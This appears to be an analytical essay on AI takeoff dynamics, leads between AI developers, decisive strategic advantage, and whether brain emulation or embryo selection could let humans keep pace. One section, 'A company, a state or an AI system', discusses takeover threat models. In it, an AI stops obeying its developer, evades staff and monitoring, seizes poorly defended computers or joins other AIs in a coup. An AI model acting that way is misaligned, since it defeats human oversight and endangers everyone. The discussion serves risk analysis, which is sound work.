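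Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to general ability.

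The table applies the lag formula to three of these gaps. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, in which the first doubling of software after full automation takes 11 days.

| Lag | Doubling every year | Every 3 months | Every month | Every 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (between American leaders) | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 8 | 350 |
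| 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | 1.4 | 3.8 | 57 | 70,000 |

A two-week lead gives a developer little advantage even at the fastest of these speeds. Bostrom's argument would work against a rival that close only if the whole takeoff fit into two weeks. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely now, because compute is limited and training runs are long. They cite a model of takeoff speeds in which even very aggressive assumptions gave a takeoff that lasted months. The argument is more plausible against a rival several months behind, which at present means an open-weight or Chinese developer.

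Public releases can hide the real lag between companies, though. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic had several unreleased models when METR studied it. Two companies that swap first place every few weeks may be equally far along, or one may be keeping a much better model for its own research.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the leaky lead

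In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length online whether a lead can last. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts that in 1968 his team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and better than almost anyone, but the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even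 at improving tools, and by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding.

Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users because a small team can't produce them all. Information also leaks, so competitors copy whoever is best. Companies that buy from one another also share in one another's success. Hanson thought that early life on Earth had eliminated every rival form, whereas farming and industry had left many winners, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

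Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered but added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's mouse made its users slightly faster at some tasks but did not change their brains. He thought recursivity, together with the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than teams of humans and their tools.

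So far the AI industry fits Hanson's picture better. Many organisations contributed to modern language models, and competitors match each advance within weeks or months. But Hanson's explanation for Engelbart's failure would be much weaker once AI did most of the research. A company with a million AI researchers could generate thousands of small insights without an outside community, and none of those researchers would leave to work for a competitor. The answer would then depend on how much of the leader's progress comes from inside the company.

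### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that a technological lead of 30 years would probably have been enough to conquer everyone else at any time since industrialisation began. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and a company might keep one for a few years by hoarding its ideas.

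Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in the last step. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the industry produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, which puts it a year ahead. If the whole industry speeds up tenfold, those 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

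He compares rival projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. Public ideas that every project can use are like a strong wind pushing both cars at once. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

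The same mistake is easy to make with 2^(L/D). A six-month lag puts the leader 64 times ahead at monthly doublings only if the lag is still six months when doublings become monthly. If doublings speed up from every 12 months to every month and the lag shrinks in proportion, from six months to two weeks, the leader remains only 1.4 times ahead. Chan and colleagues' case of a rival three months behind at ten times today's pace also depends on the lag staying at three months.

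Kokotajlo now thinks that when many projects share in the takeoff, a strong force automatically works against any one of them gaining a decisive advantage. He still thinks a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one. A reader of the review added that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as research does. If research became ten times faster, a secret that still took a year to leak would protect ten times as many ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would be enough.

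This correction is persuasive, and it makes Hanson's question central. A lag stays the same length if the leader's AI does research only for the leader, but it shrinks if better AI speeds up everyone's work at the same time. The leading companies now sell their best released models to almost anyone, including people at competing laboratories, so much of the acceleration is shared.

### What shortens a lag and what lengthens it

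Publishing a method immediately removes the lag for that method. Selling a model gives away less, but competitors can still train their own models to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wide belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those developers deny it. American companies have strengthened their defences and now hide more of their models' reasoning.

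Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Little seems to pass between the United States and China this way at the moment. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for trying out new ideas. Researchers who move between American competitors face neither drawback.

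Theft can shorten a lag most abruptly, because a stolen model is as good as the original. But the thief does not get the leader's chips, and the gap in compute determines how quickly the leader pulls ahead again. Suppose the thief has a ninth of the leader's compute, as China would if the United States had the ninefold advantage that Parrack describes. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.6, the thief's software improves about 3.7 times more slowly. If both start with the same model and the leader doubles its efficiency every month, the leader's efficiency grows by a factor of 64 in six months, while the thief's grows by a factor of about 3.

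Compute is also where the United States has tried hardest to lengthen China's lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed models as a result. Together with the defences against distillation, the tighter rules might extend China's lag from between three and six months to about nine. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

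Secrecy lengthens the time rivals need to catch up, but a company that stops selling its best models loses revenue, and competitors that do sell theirs can outspend it. A government could remove this financial pressure by funding a secret project itself. Kokotajlo's review lists several ways a lead can sustain itself: a known leader attracts talent and investment, its users supply data, and a large company can lobby for regulations that its competitors find hard to meet.

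### Who controls which explosion

How far one party can pull ahead also depends on what it needs from others. Davidson and colleagues compare intelligence explosions driven by software alone, by software and better chip technology, and by the whole industrial chain, including factories.

| Explosion | Who controls it | Countries most involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high, perhaps a single company |
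| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and factories | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy companies | The same countries, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

A leader can drive a software explosion with what it already owns, so no outside supplier can block it. Once the leader needs better chips, a Dutch machine maker or a Taiwanese chipmaker can bargain or refuse. If growth depends on building factories very quickly, countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules have an advantage. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this may favour authoritarian states, which might also be able to sustain higher savings and investment.

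Rivals would also have more time to join an explosion that requires new chip factories than one that requires only training new models. A six-month lag covers two rounds of training a leading model but only part of the time needed to build a factory.

Power would be widely distributed in the slower explosions, but this would protect rivals less if a large software explosion came first. By the time the leader needed new chips, its AI might already be good enough to outbargain its suppliers, break into their systems or design alternatives to what they sell. If the software explosion stopped after a small gain, the suppliers would be in a much stronger position.

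### When a lead is decisive

There is no formula for how large a lead has to be for the leader to take control. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* asserts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *counter considerations on ai arms races* treats this claim, that some possible AI technology would let one of today's superpowers dominate all others, as a premise that needs its own argument. Further premises are needed to show that a particular country should race to build it.

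One way to estimate how large a lead a project would need is to compare its output with the world's. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, participants considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano pointed out that even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. After a thousandfold rise, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of those gains to reach the same size, so the growth of AI companies since then has made the comparison less reassuring.

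Another participant objected that a project does not need to outproduce the world to dominate it. It could steal, or aim only at the few things that matter most, such as the armies of the major powers. Christiano answered that an AI project looks better suited to production than to war, and that a government would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the reverse. He worried more about what is valuable changing suddenly. If AI research unexpectedly became worth more than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

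A few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec and Inca empires, each with millions of people. Participants in Grace's discussion objected that these victories owed much to European diseases and to the large numbers of local rebels who joined the invaders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also recruit human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war between people. The possibility of recruiting allies makes conquest by a small force more plausible, but superior weapons alone did not defeat those empires.

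The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. One participant thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. It is therefore unclear whether the nuclear monopoly gave the United States a decisive advantage.

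#### Willingness to use it

The United States did not try either, perhaps partly because of the risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world dominance and ruin, but an AI with different goals might accept it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* emphasises that bombing 20 Soviet cities would have killed an incalculable number of people and might have lacked public support. It contrasts this with a hypothetical country that could disarm every other at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging a building. A leader might find that much easier to justify, especially if it believed that a rival would soon have the same switch.

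A leader could also dominate without attacking anyone. It might persuade other countries to give up their own advanced AI for the sake of global unity, or keep others from developing certain technologies. Yudkowsky made the related point that a mind more powerful than all others need not kill people or tell them what to do. Whether it does depends on its goals. We can infer less from the speed of takeoff about whether a leader would be willing to dominate than about any other step in the argument, though a short window puts pressure on a hesitant leader to decide.

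### A company, a state or an AI system

A company is the least likely of the three to rule by itself, at least openly. Its closest competitors are only weeks behind, it has no army, and its data centres are on some government's territory. The June export-control order showed how quickly the American government can shut down a company's models. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he could imagine a major power pulling far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not a smaller group such as a corporation. Kokotajlo responded in the review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was thinking of a company taking over the American government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhanded tactics, rather than fighting it. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the heads of a leading project could use its AI to carry out a coup.

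A state starts with an army, the power to tax and the legal means to combine its companies' chips and staff. The leading state also has a longer lead than the leading company, since China trails the United States by months while American companies trail one another by weeks. But a state faces other states' nuclear weapons, which a company does not. A large lead in AI would be decisive only if it could neutralise those weapons or make their owners unwilling to use them, and nobody has shown that AI could do either.

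If the leading company's AI stopped obeying it, the AI would already have the company's lead over rival developers. Its most immediate opponents would be the company's staff and monitoring systems, which would have to notice in time. Yudkowsky mentioned another route, in which an AI takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. Kokotajlo has also described many powerful AI systems joining together against the existing order, in something like a coup. If systems from several companies did that, a close race between the companies would offer little protection.

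One of these cases can lead to another. A company might take over a state and then lose control of the AI it used to do so. A short lag between companies is therefore not evidence that no singleton can form.

### What rivals can do before they are overtaken

A rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to act while it still can. If a leader convinces its rivals that superintelligence will give it permanent dominance, it gives them more reason to attack first.

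Some strategists want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses one such proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Each power would know that a bid for dominance would lead the others to sabotage its AI projects, through cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. This requires rivals to detect the bid in time. Satellites can spot data centres, but they could miss a software explosion, because better algorithms would not change how the buildings look.

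Sabotage may also slow a leader less than the share of chips destroyed would suggest. If λ is 0.6, destroying half of the leader's chips would slow its software progress by only about a third, and destroying nine-tenths would still leave that progress at a quarter of its former speed. The attacker would gain time but risk a war. Stealing the leader's best model might help a rival more, provided the rival had enough chips to use it.

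Rivals can also combine. With the same λ, five equal developers that pooled their chips would make software progress about 2.6 times as fast as one alone, before any loss from working together. Sharing their secret ideas might also close a lag of weeks at once. But each would have to trust the others with its most valuable secrets, and everyone else might come to fear a successful alliance as the new leader.

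Agreements between rivals can make losing less frightening. Hanson observed that companies that own large shares in one another mind less when a competitor wins and are more willing to share information. Yudkowsky added that binding agreements to divide the proceeds could also help. *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and others, would have the United States and China show each other their AI research in great detail, so that each could check that the other was not racing ahead in secret.

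The wish for a safe lead makes it harder to slow down or reach an agreement. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian rivals, and therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, any lead can seem too small to allow a slowdown. China also has less reason to accept an agreement that would lock in the gap at its widest.

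An agreement strong enough to prevent any country from breaking away might itself amount to a singleton. Bostrom thought that a singleton created in advance could prevent arms races and share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by whoever won the race. The main drawback he named is that a badly governed singleton, unlike a badly governed state, would have no neighbours that could overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people a better example.

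## Whether brain emulation could let humans keep up

People who can neither slow AI down nor respond to it in time might still try to keep pace by becoming more capable themselves. Four tests show whether a given route would let them:

- When does it become available? An enhancement that arrives years after a takeoff has ended can't help anyone keep up during it.
- How large is the gain?
- How soon can people repeat it? Suppose a treatment made someone a hundred times as capable but worked only once. An AI that had been that person's equal and doubled its ability every three months would catch up in 20 months.
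- Does the same advance help machines more? If faster chips make enhanced people twice as fast and AI ten times as fast, the people fall further behind.

Gene-based enhancement and brain implants would leave people with biological brains. Whole brain emulation would turn a person into software, which could benefit from better chips and code much as AI does. It could therefore bring the largest gains, and people could repeat them. Its weaknesses are that it may arrive too late and that the same technology would also help AI.

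### From a brain to a program

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps needed to emulate a brain, following a workshop in Oxford with experts in neuroscience, scanning and computing. They think a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others would be enough, even without first understanding how a brain produces thought.

Emulation starts with scanning a dead brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, which destroys it, and image each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's consensus was that the images would have to show details as small as 5 nanometres.

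Software then has to turn the images into a working model. It corrects distortions, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It also has to estimate how strongly and quickly each part responds. A computer can then run the model by recalculating the state of every part at least a thousand times per simulated second.

The emulation also needs a body, simulated or robotic, and surroundings to act in. Simulating these would take little computing power compared with emulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a set of human muscles would take about 10^14 calculations a second, and a world convincing to all the senses several times that. A newly started emulation might still need time to learn to stand up.

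Brain emulation assumes scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail the finer workings no longer matter individually. Computers have this property, since a programmer can predict what a chip will do without tracking its electrons, but turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation may be impossible in practice.

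### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to run one human brain at normal speed. Each row of the table adds detail to the row above.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory, in terabytes | When $1 million would buy the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firing of each neuron and the state of its connections | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
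| Electrical currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044 to 2087 |
| Proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100 million | 2052 to 2100 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 to 2201 |

The earlier dates assume that processing gets cheaper at the past rate for supercomputers, and the later ones assume the past rate for ordinary computers. A billion-dollar project could start 11 to 19 years sooner.

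In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought a level in the first three rows would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might have to include protein complexes. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron changed an animal's decision, which suggests that small errors can have large effects. But real brains are noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than the noise might behave as the original could have. Nobody has settled the matter, because that would require running the same brain at several levels of detail and comparing the results with the living animal.

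Processing power is no longer the obstacle for the simplest brain models. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, calculate that a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips could in theory do more than 10^20 low-precision calculations a second. That would be enough to simulate a hundred human brains if the model includes only the firing of neurons, but only a hundredth of one brain if it also includes electrical currents. Real simulations would fall short of these figures because memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than the chips' processing speed.

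### Flies, mice and a speck of human cortex

In 2024, the largest brain with a complete wiring map, or connectome, was an adult female fruit fly's, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the wiring, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors.

The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a model of the fly's brain from the map. Every neuron in the model works the same way, adding up its inputs, gradually losing charge and firing when it reaches a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain. When they activated simulated taste and touch neurons, the model's predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons.

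This result supports the view that a fairly simple model might be enough. But feeding and grooming are among the best-understood fly behaviours, and many of the tests involved short chains of neurons between a sense organ and a muscle. The simulated neurons also do not fire until someone stimulates them, and the model cannot learn.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but can't form memories because its synapses never change. The article also reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly, but this appears to be Shiu's score for the brain model, not a measurement of how well the fly walks.

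Scientists have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses. By early 2025, people had checked the main outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons. The consortium also recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, which makes the dataset unusually useful for learning how structure relates to function.

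Brain simulations can be much larger than brain maps. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of nearly ten million neurons that ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. The model's builders used general databases of mouse cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse cortex rather than a particular mouse's.

Estimates of the time and money needed to map a complete mouse connectome have fallen sharply. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a co-author of the 2025 report, now estimates about five years and $100 million. The 2025 report, however, says that proofreading alone could cost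 more than $1 billion at current prices.

Most of the difference depends on whether new tracing methods work as well on a whole brain as they do in trials. One of them is Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system that reportedly made proofreading 84 times as productive on high-quality images. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million, which would use up most or all of the $100 million before any spending on microscopes. The lower estimate therefore also relies on cheaper imaging and on staining methods that give each neuron its own colour. If the lower estimate is right, a fully funded project that began now could finish around the end of 2031.

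A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's and more than 600,000 times as many as a fly's. If a mouse connectome cost $100 million, a human one would cost about $120 billion at the same cost per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail for a connectome is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and the first release of the data included only 104 fully checked neurons.

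### What a wiring map leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists published their wiring in 1986. Forty years later, simulated worms can perform some basic behaviours, but nobody has a faithful emulation of one. Researchers still haven't measured the electrical responses of many of the worm's neurons, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

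A map made with an electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and how large the synapse between them is. It shows little about the synapse's chemistry, such as which receptors it contains. To simulate the brain, a modeller needs to know how strong the signal is at each synapse, how quickly the synapse weakens with repeated use and how experience changes it. Each neuron also has its own firing threshold, and hormones and other chemicals can alter the behaviour of whole regions. Shiu's team managed with one number for synaptic strength, but a person's memories probably depend heavily on differences between synapses, and a human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses.

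Recording a living brain would supply some of these values, but no method can record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. The most neurons recorded at once in mice is about a million, near the brain's surface because light scatters in deeper tissue. In people, surgeons have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time with a single probe. Even good recordings may not be enough to determine the values, since different sets of values can produce the same activity.

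Scientists would therefore have to infer function from structure. There is some evidence that this can work. In one area of mouse cortex, a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning such rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, then applying them to mammals. No one knows whether the rules would carry over. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that money can readily buy more microscopes and computers but is less effective at filling gaps in neuroscience.

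Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but they guessed how those neurons are wired together. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. They estimated the wiring from scans of one team member's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

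The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports another plan, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model can learn to imitate a brain's output without working the way the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

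### Speed, copies and edits

If all this worked, an emulated person could think faster by running on more chips. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate implies that simulating one person's brain at the level of firing neurons would take about 1,000 H100s at normal speed and 10,000 at ten times that speed. If the model had to include electrical currents, it would take ten million H100s to run at normal speed.

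Copying would be a larger change from ordinary life. Training a surgeon takes decades, but an emulated surgeon would be a file of perhaps 8,000 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second could copy in 22 hours. Copies could work in parallel, and a backup could replace a damaged one. But as with copies of an AI, each extra copy would probably add less to a research team than the last.

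Editing could in principle raise ability itself, for example by adding neurons or changing how easily synapses learn. The 2008 plan is appealing because engineers could build an emulation without understanding how the brain works, but without that understanding they would not know what to change. They could make random changes to copies and keep the ones that helped, but that would mean experimenting on people, and many of the copies might suffer.

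An AI company would have the same chips. If an AI could do an emulated researcher's work on ten H100s, the company could run a hundred AIs for the price of one emulation. New chips would make both cheaper without changing that ratio. AI developers can also redesign their systems freely, while an emulation has to keep working like one particular brain. Emulated people might therefore lose ground to AI even if they thought much faster than biological people.

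Brain emulation would benefit only the people who were scanned. Emulating a billion people at normal speed would take a trillion H100s, even at the lowest plausible level of detail. Everyone else would face both AIs and emulations that think faster than they do, although the emulations might have human memories and loyalties.

### When emulations improve emulations

Emulated researchers could also start an intelligence explosion, broadly defined, by working on the software that runs them. *Emulations Go Foom*, an essay from Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, describes how this might begin. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first working emulation would be expensive, so its makers would look for details they could leave out while checking that the emulated person stayed sane.

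Hanson thought the cost of emulation would easily fall by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be much harder to find. He doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead, and he expected leaks and rival sellers to spread the technology. In his view, the world economy would grow much faster than before, and emulations and their owners would dominate it, but no single project would take over.

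Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the cost-cutting stage could contribute to a rapid takeoff. A project could copy its best engineers and have the copies work on making emulations cheaper. If it could afford ten copies at first, a hundredfold drop in cost would let it run 1,000 on the same budget, and a second such drop would let it run 100,000.

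This is the same loop as in AI research, with cheaper emulations in place of more efficient AI, so it speeds up only while r is above 1. Hanson in effect expected r to fall below 1 early. He may well be right about emulations in the strict sense, because once engineers have removed every unnecessary detail, further savings require changing how the mind works, which would mean designing a new kind of AI. But the number of researchers could rise from ten to 100,000 before the savings ran out, and a year's lead would matter a great deal if the rise happened within that year.

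AI has since reached the stage that both of them imagined for emulations. Anthropic's models already speed up their own development, while the most advanced animal emulation is of a fly and has no memory. If human emulations arrive, they will more likely contribute to an intelligence explosion already under way than start one.

### Brain data that helps AI first

Research on emulation might also speed up the arrival of the AI that people hoped to keep up with. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the fields that could use partial results. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later warned that engineers might copy enough of the brain's methods to build a powerful AI before anyone could emulate a person, and that such an AI might not share human values. He added that people would still have to deal with AI after emulation succeeded, because emulated researchers would probably build it.

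Some work already resembles this on a small scale. Lappalainen and colleagues used partial wiring maps of a fly's visual system to build a network of about 45,000 neurons, then trained it on film clips to detect motion. They needed neither a whole brain nor a particular fly's memories. A company that wanted a better learning method would likewise want the brain's general rules. Researchers would probably discover those before they could read the details of one person's brain.

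The worry that brain mapping would speed up AI was stronger when AI was far from human ability and the brain was the only working example of general intelligence. AI developers have since made most of their progress without connectomes, and nothing suggests that a better fly connectome would speed them up much today. Brain mapping could matter more if current AI methods stalled, or if brain research revealed how people learn so much from so little data.

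### Whether the emulation is the person

Someone who hopes to keep up through emulation needs the emulation to be them, or at least to carry on what they care about. Sandberg and Bostrom put this at the top of their list of success criteria but left the philosophical question open.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive being uploaded and one that they would. If a scan left the original brain unharmed, the original person would wake up beside the copy. The copy would then seem to be somebody else, and it is hard to see why destroying the original would change that. But suppose surgeons replaced 1% of a brain each month with circuits that worked exactly the same way. If the person survived each operation, they would survive all hundred and end up with no biological brain. Slicing up a preserved brain to scan it is closer to the first case, and nobody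 knows how to carry out the gradual replacement.

People also disagree about whether a person's identity depends on their particular body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that temperament and skills depend on a person's own hormones, muscles and limbs, so an emulation with a generic body would lack part of who that person is. Others reply that people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through implants without becoming someone else.

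Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. If it does, that would be good evidence that memories survive the process, but it couldn't show whether the animal itself survived.

Whether an emulation that is only a very good copy of a person is enough depends on the goal of keeping up. It fails completely if the goal is for that particular person to live through the takeoff and take part in it, but it may be good enough for minds with human values to keep some influence, provided that nobody edits those values away to make it a better worker.

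### If AI builds the emulation

The best hope for an early emulation is that AI will speed up the research, as it already has for wiring maps. In the early 1970s, scientists gave up on computers and traced the worm's neurons on photographic prints with coloured pens, Gerry Rubin of the Janelia Research Campus recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. In 2018, people took 11.2 hours on average to reconstruct a fly neuron. For the 2024 map, proofreading one took 19 minutes, and AI did almost all the reconstruction for the male fly map that Janelia and Google announced in September 2026.

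AI could also help find the rules that link structure to function, but growing animals, recording their brains and building thousands of microscopes would be harder to speed up. The Asimov Press essay says a human emulation will probably run within "the next few decades". The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development.

Suppose human brain emulation would take another 30 years without AI's help, but AI speeds up all research tenfold. Emulation would then arrive in three years, but AI would make 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. An equal speedup would therefore leave emulation just as far behind AI. To catch up, emulation would have to speed up more than AI research, even though emulation research depends on more physical work.

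The order could still matter less if AI's lead stopped growing. For example, AI software might reach the limit of what a fixed stock of chips allows, and emulated people could narrow the gap before new hardware arrived. Governments could also hold AI at a level where it was useful for neuroscience but not yet far beyond human ability. The Asimov Press essay was written by someone who took up emulation mainly in the hope of making AI safer, and who is now less sure of that plan because AI is moving so fast.

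AI would probably trace the neurons, estimate the missing values and write the code for the first emulation of a person. The person's friends could talk to the emulation and judge whether it seemed right, but they would most likely need another AI to check whether the first had made subtle changes among the 100 trillion synapses.

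## Whether biotechnology or brain-computer interfaces could let humans keep up

Biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces are less radical than brain emulation, and people already use early versions of both. Some fertility patients choose embryos partly by predicted intelligence, and more than 30 people have received brain implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Kian Sadeghi, founder of the embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics, advertised its newest product in September 2026 with the words "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Whether these technologies could let humans keep up with AI depends on the same four questions as emulation: when a method becomes available, how much intelligence it adds, how soon people can repeat it, and whether it helps machines more than humans.

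### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and implant one of the embryos. Each embryo inherits a different random half of each parent's genes, so the embryos differ as siblings do. Embryo selection means reading the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and implanting the one with the highest polygenic score.

To build such a score for intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and find many common genetic variants, each associated with a very slightly higher or lower result. The score adds up the variants in an embryo's DNA, giving more weight to those with a stronger association.

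The gain from embryo selection depends on how widely the scores of a couple's embryos spread and on how many standard deviations the best one is above their average. Testing more embryos increases only the second, and only slowly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 2 embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 and the best of 100 is 2.51. The increase is slow because the hundredth embryo has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all the others, and when it does, the margin is usually very small.

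Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, give an approximate formula for the average gain:

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(log n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and n is the number of embryos. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 multiplies the gain by about 1.7 according to this formula, or by 2.1 in an exact calculation. A score that explained four times as much of the variation in IQ would double r, and so double the gain.

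In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated how much selection could raise IQ if genetic scores captured all the common variants that affect it. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would then have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The table compares their results with two later estimates that use real scores.

| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | Nucleus, 2026 |
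|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 IQ points | – | – |
| Best of 5 | – | 2.5 | about 5 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 3 | about 7 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | – | – |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | less than 65 | – | – |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | less than 130 | – | – |

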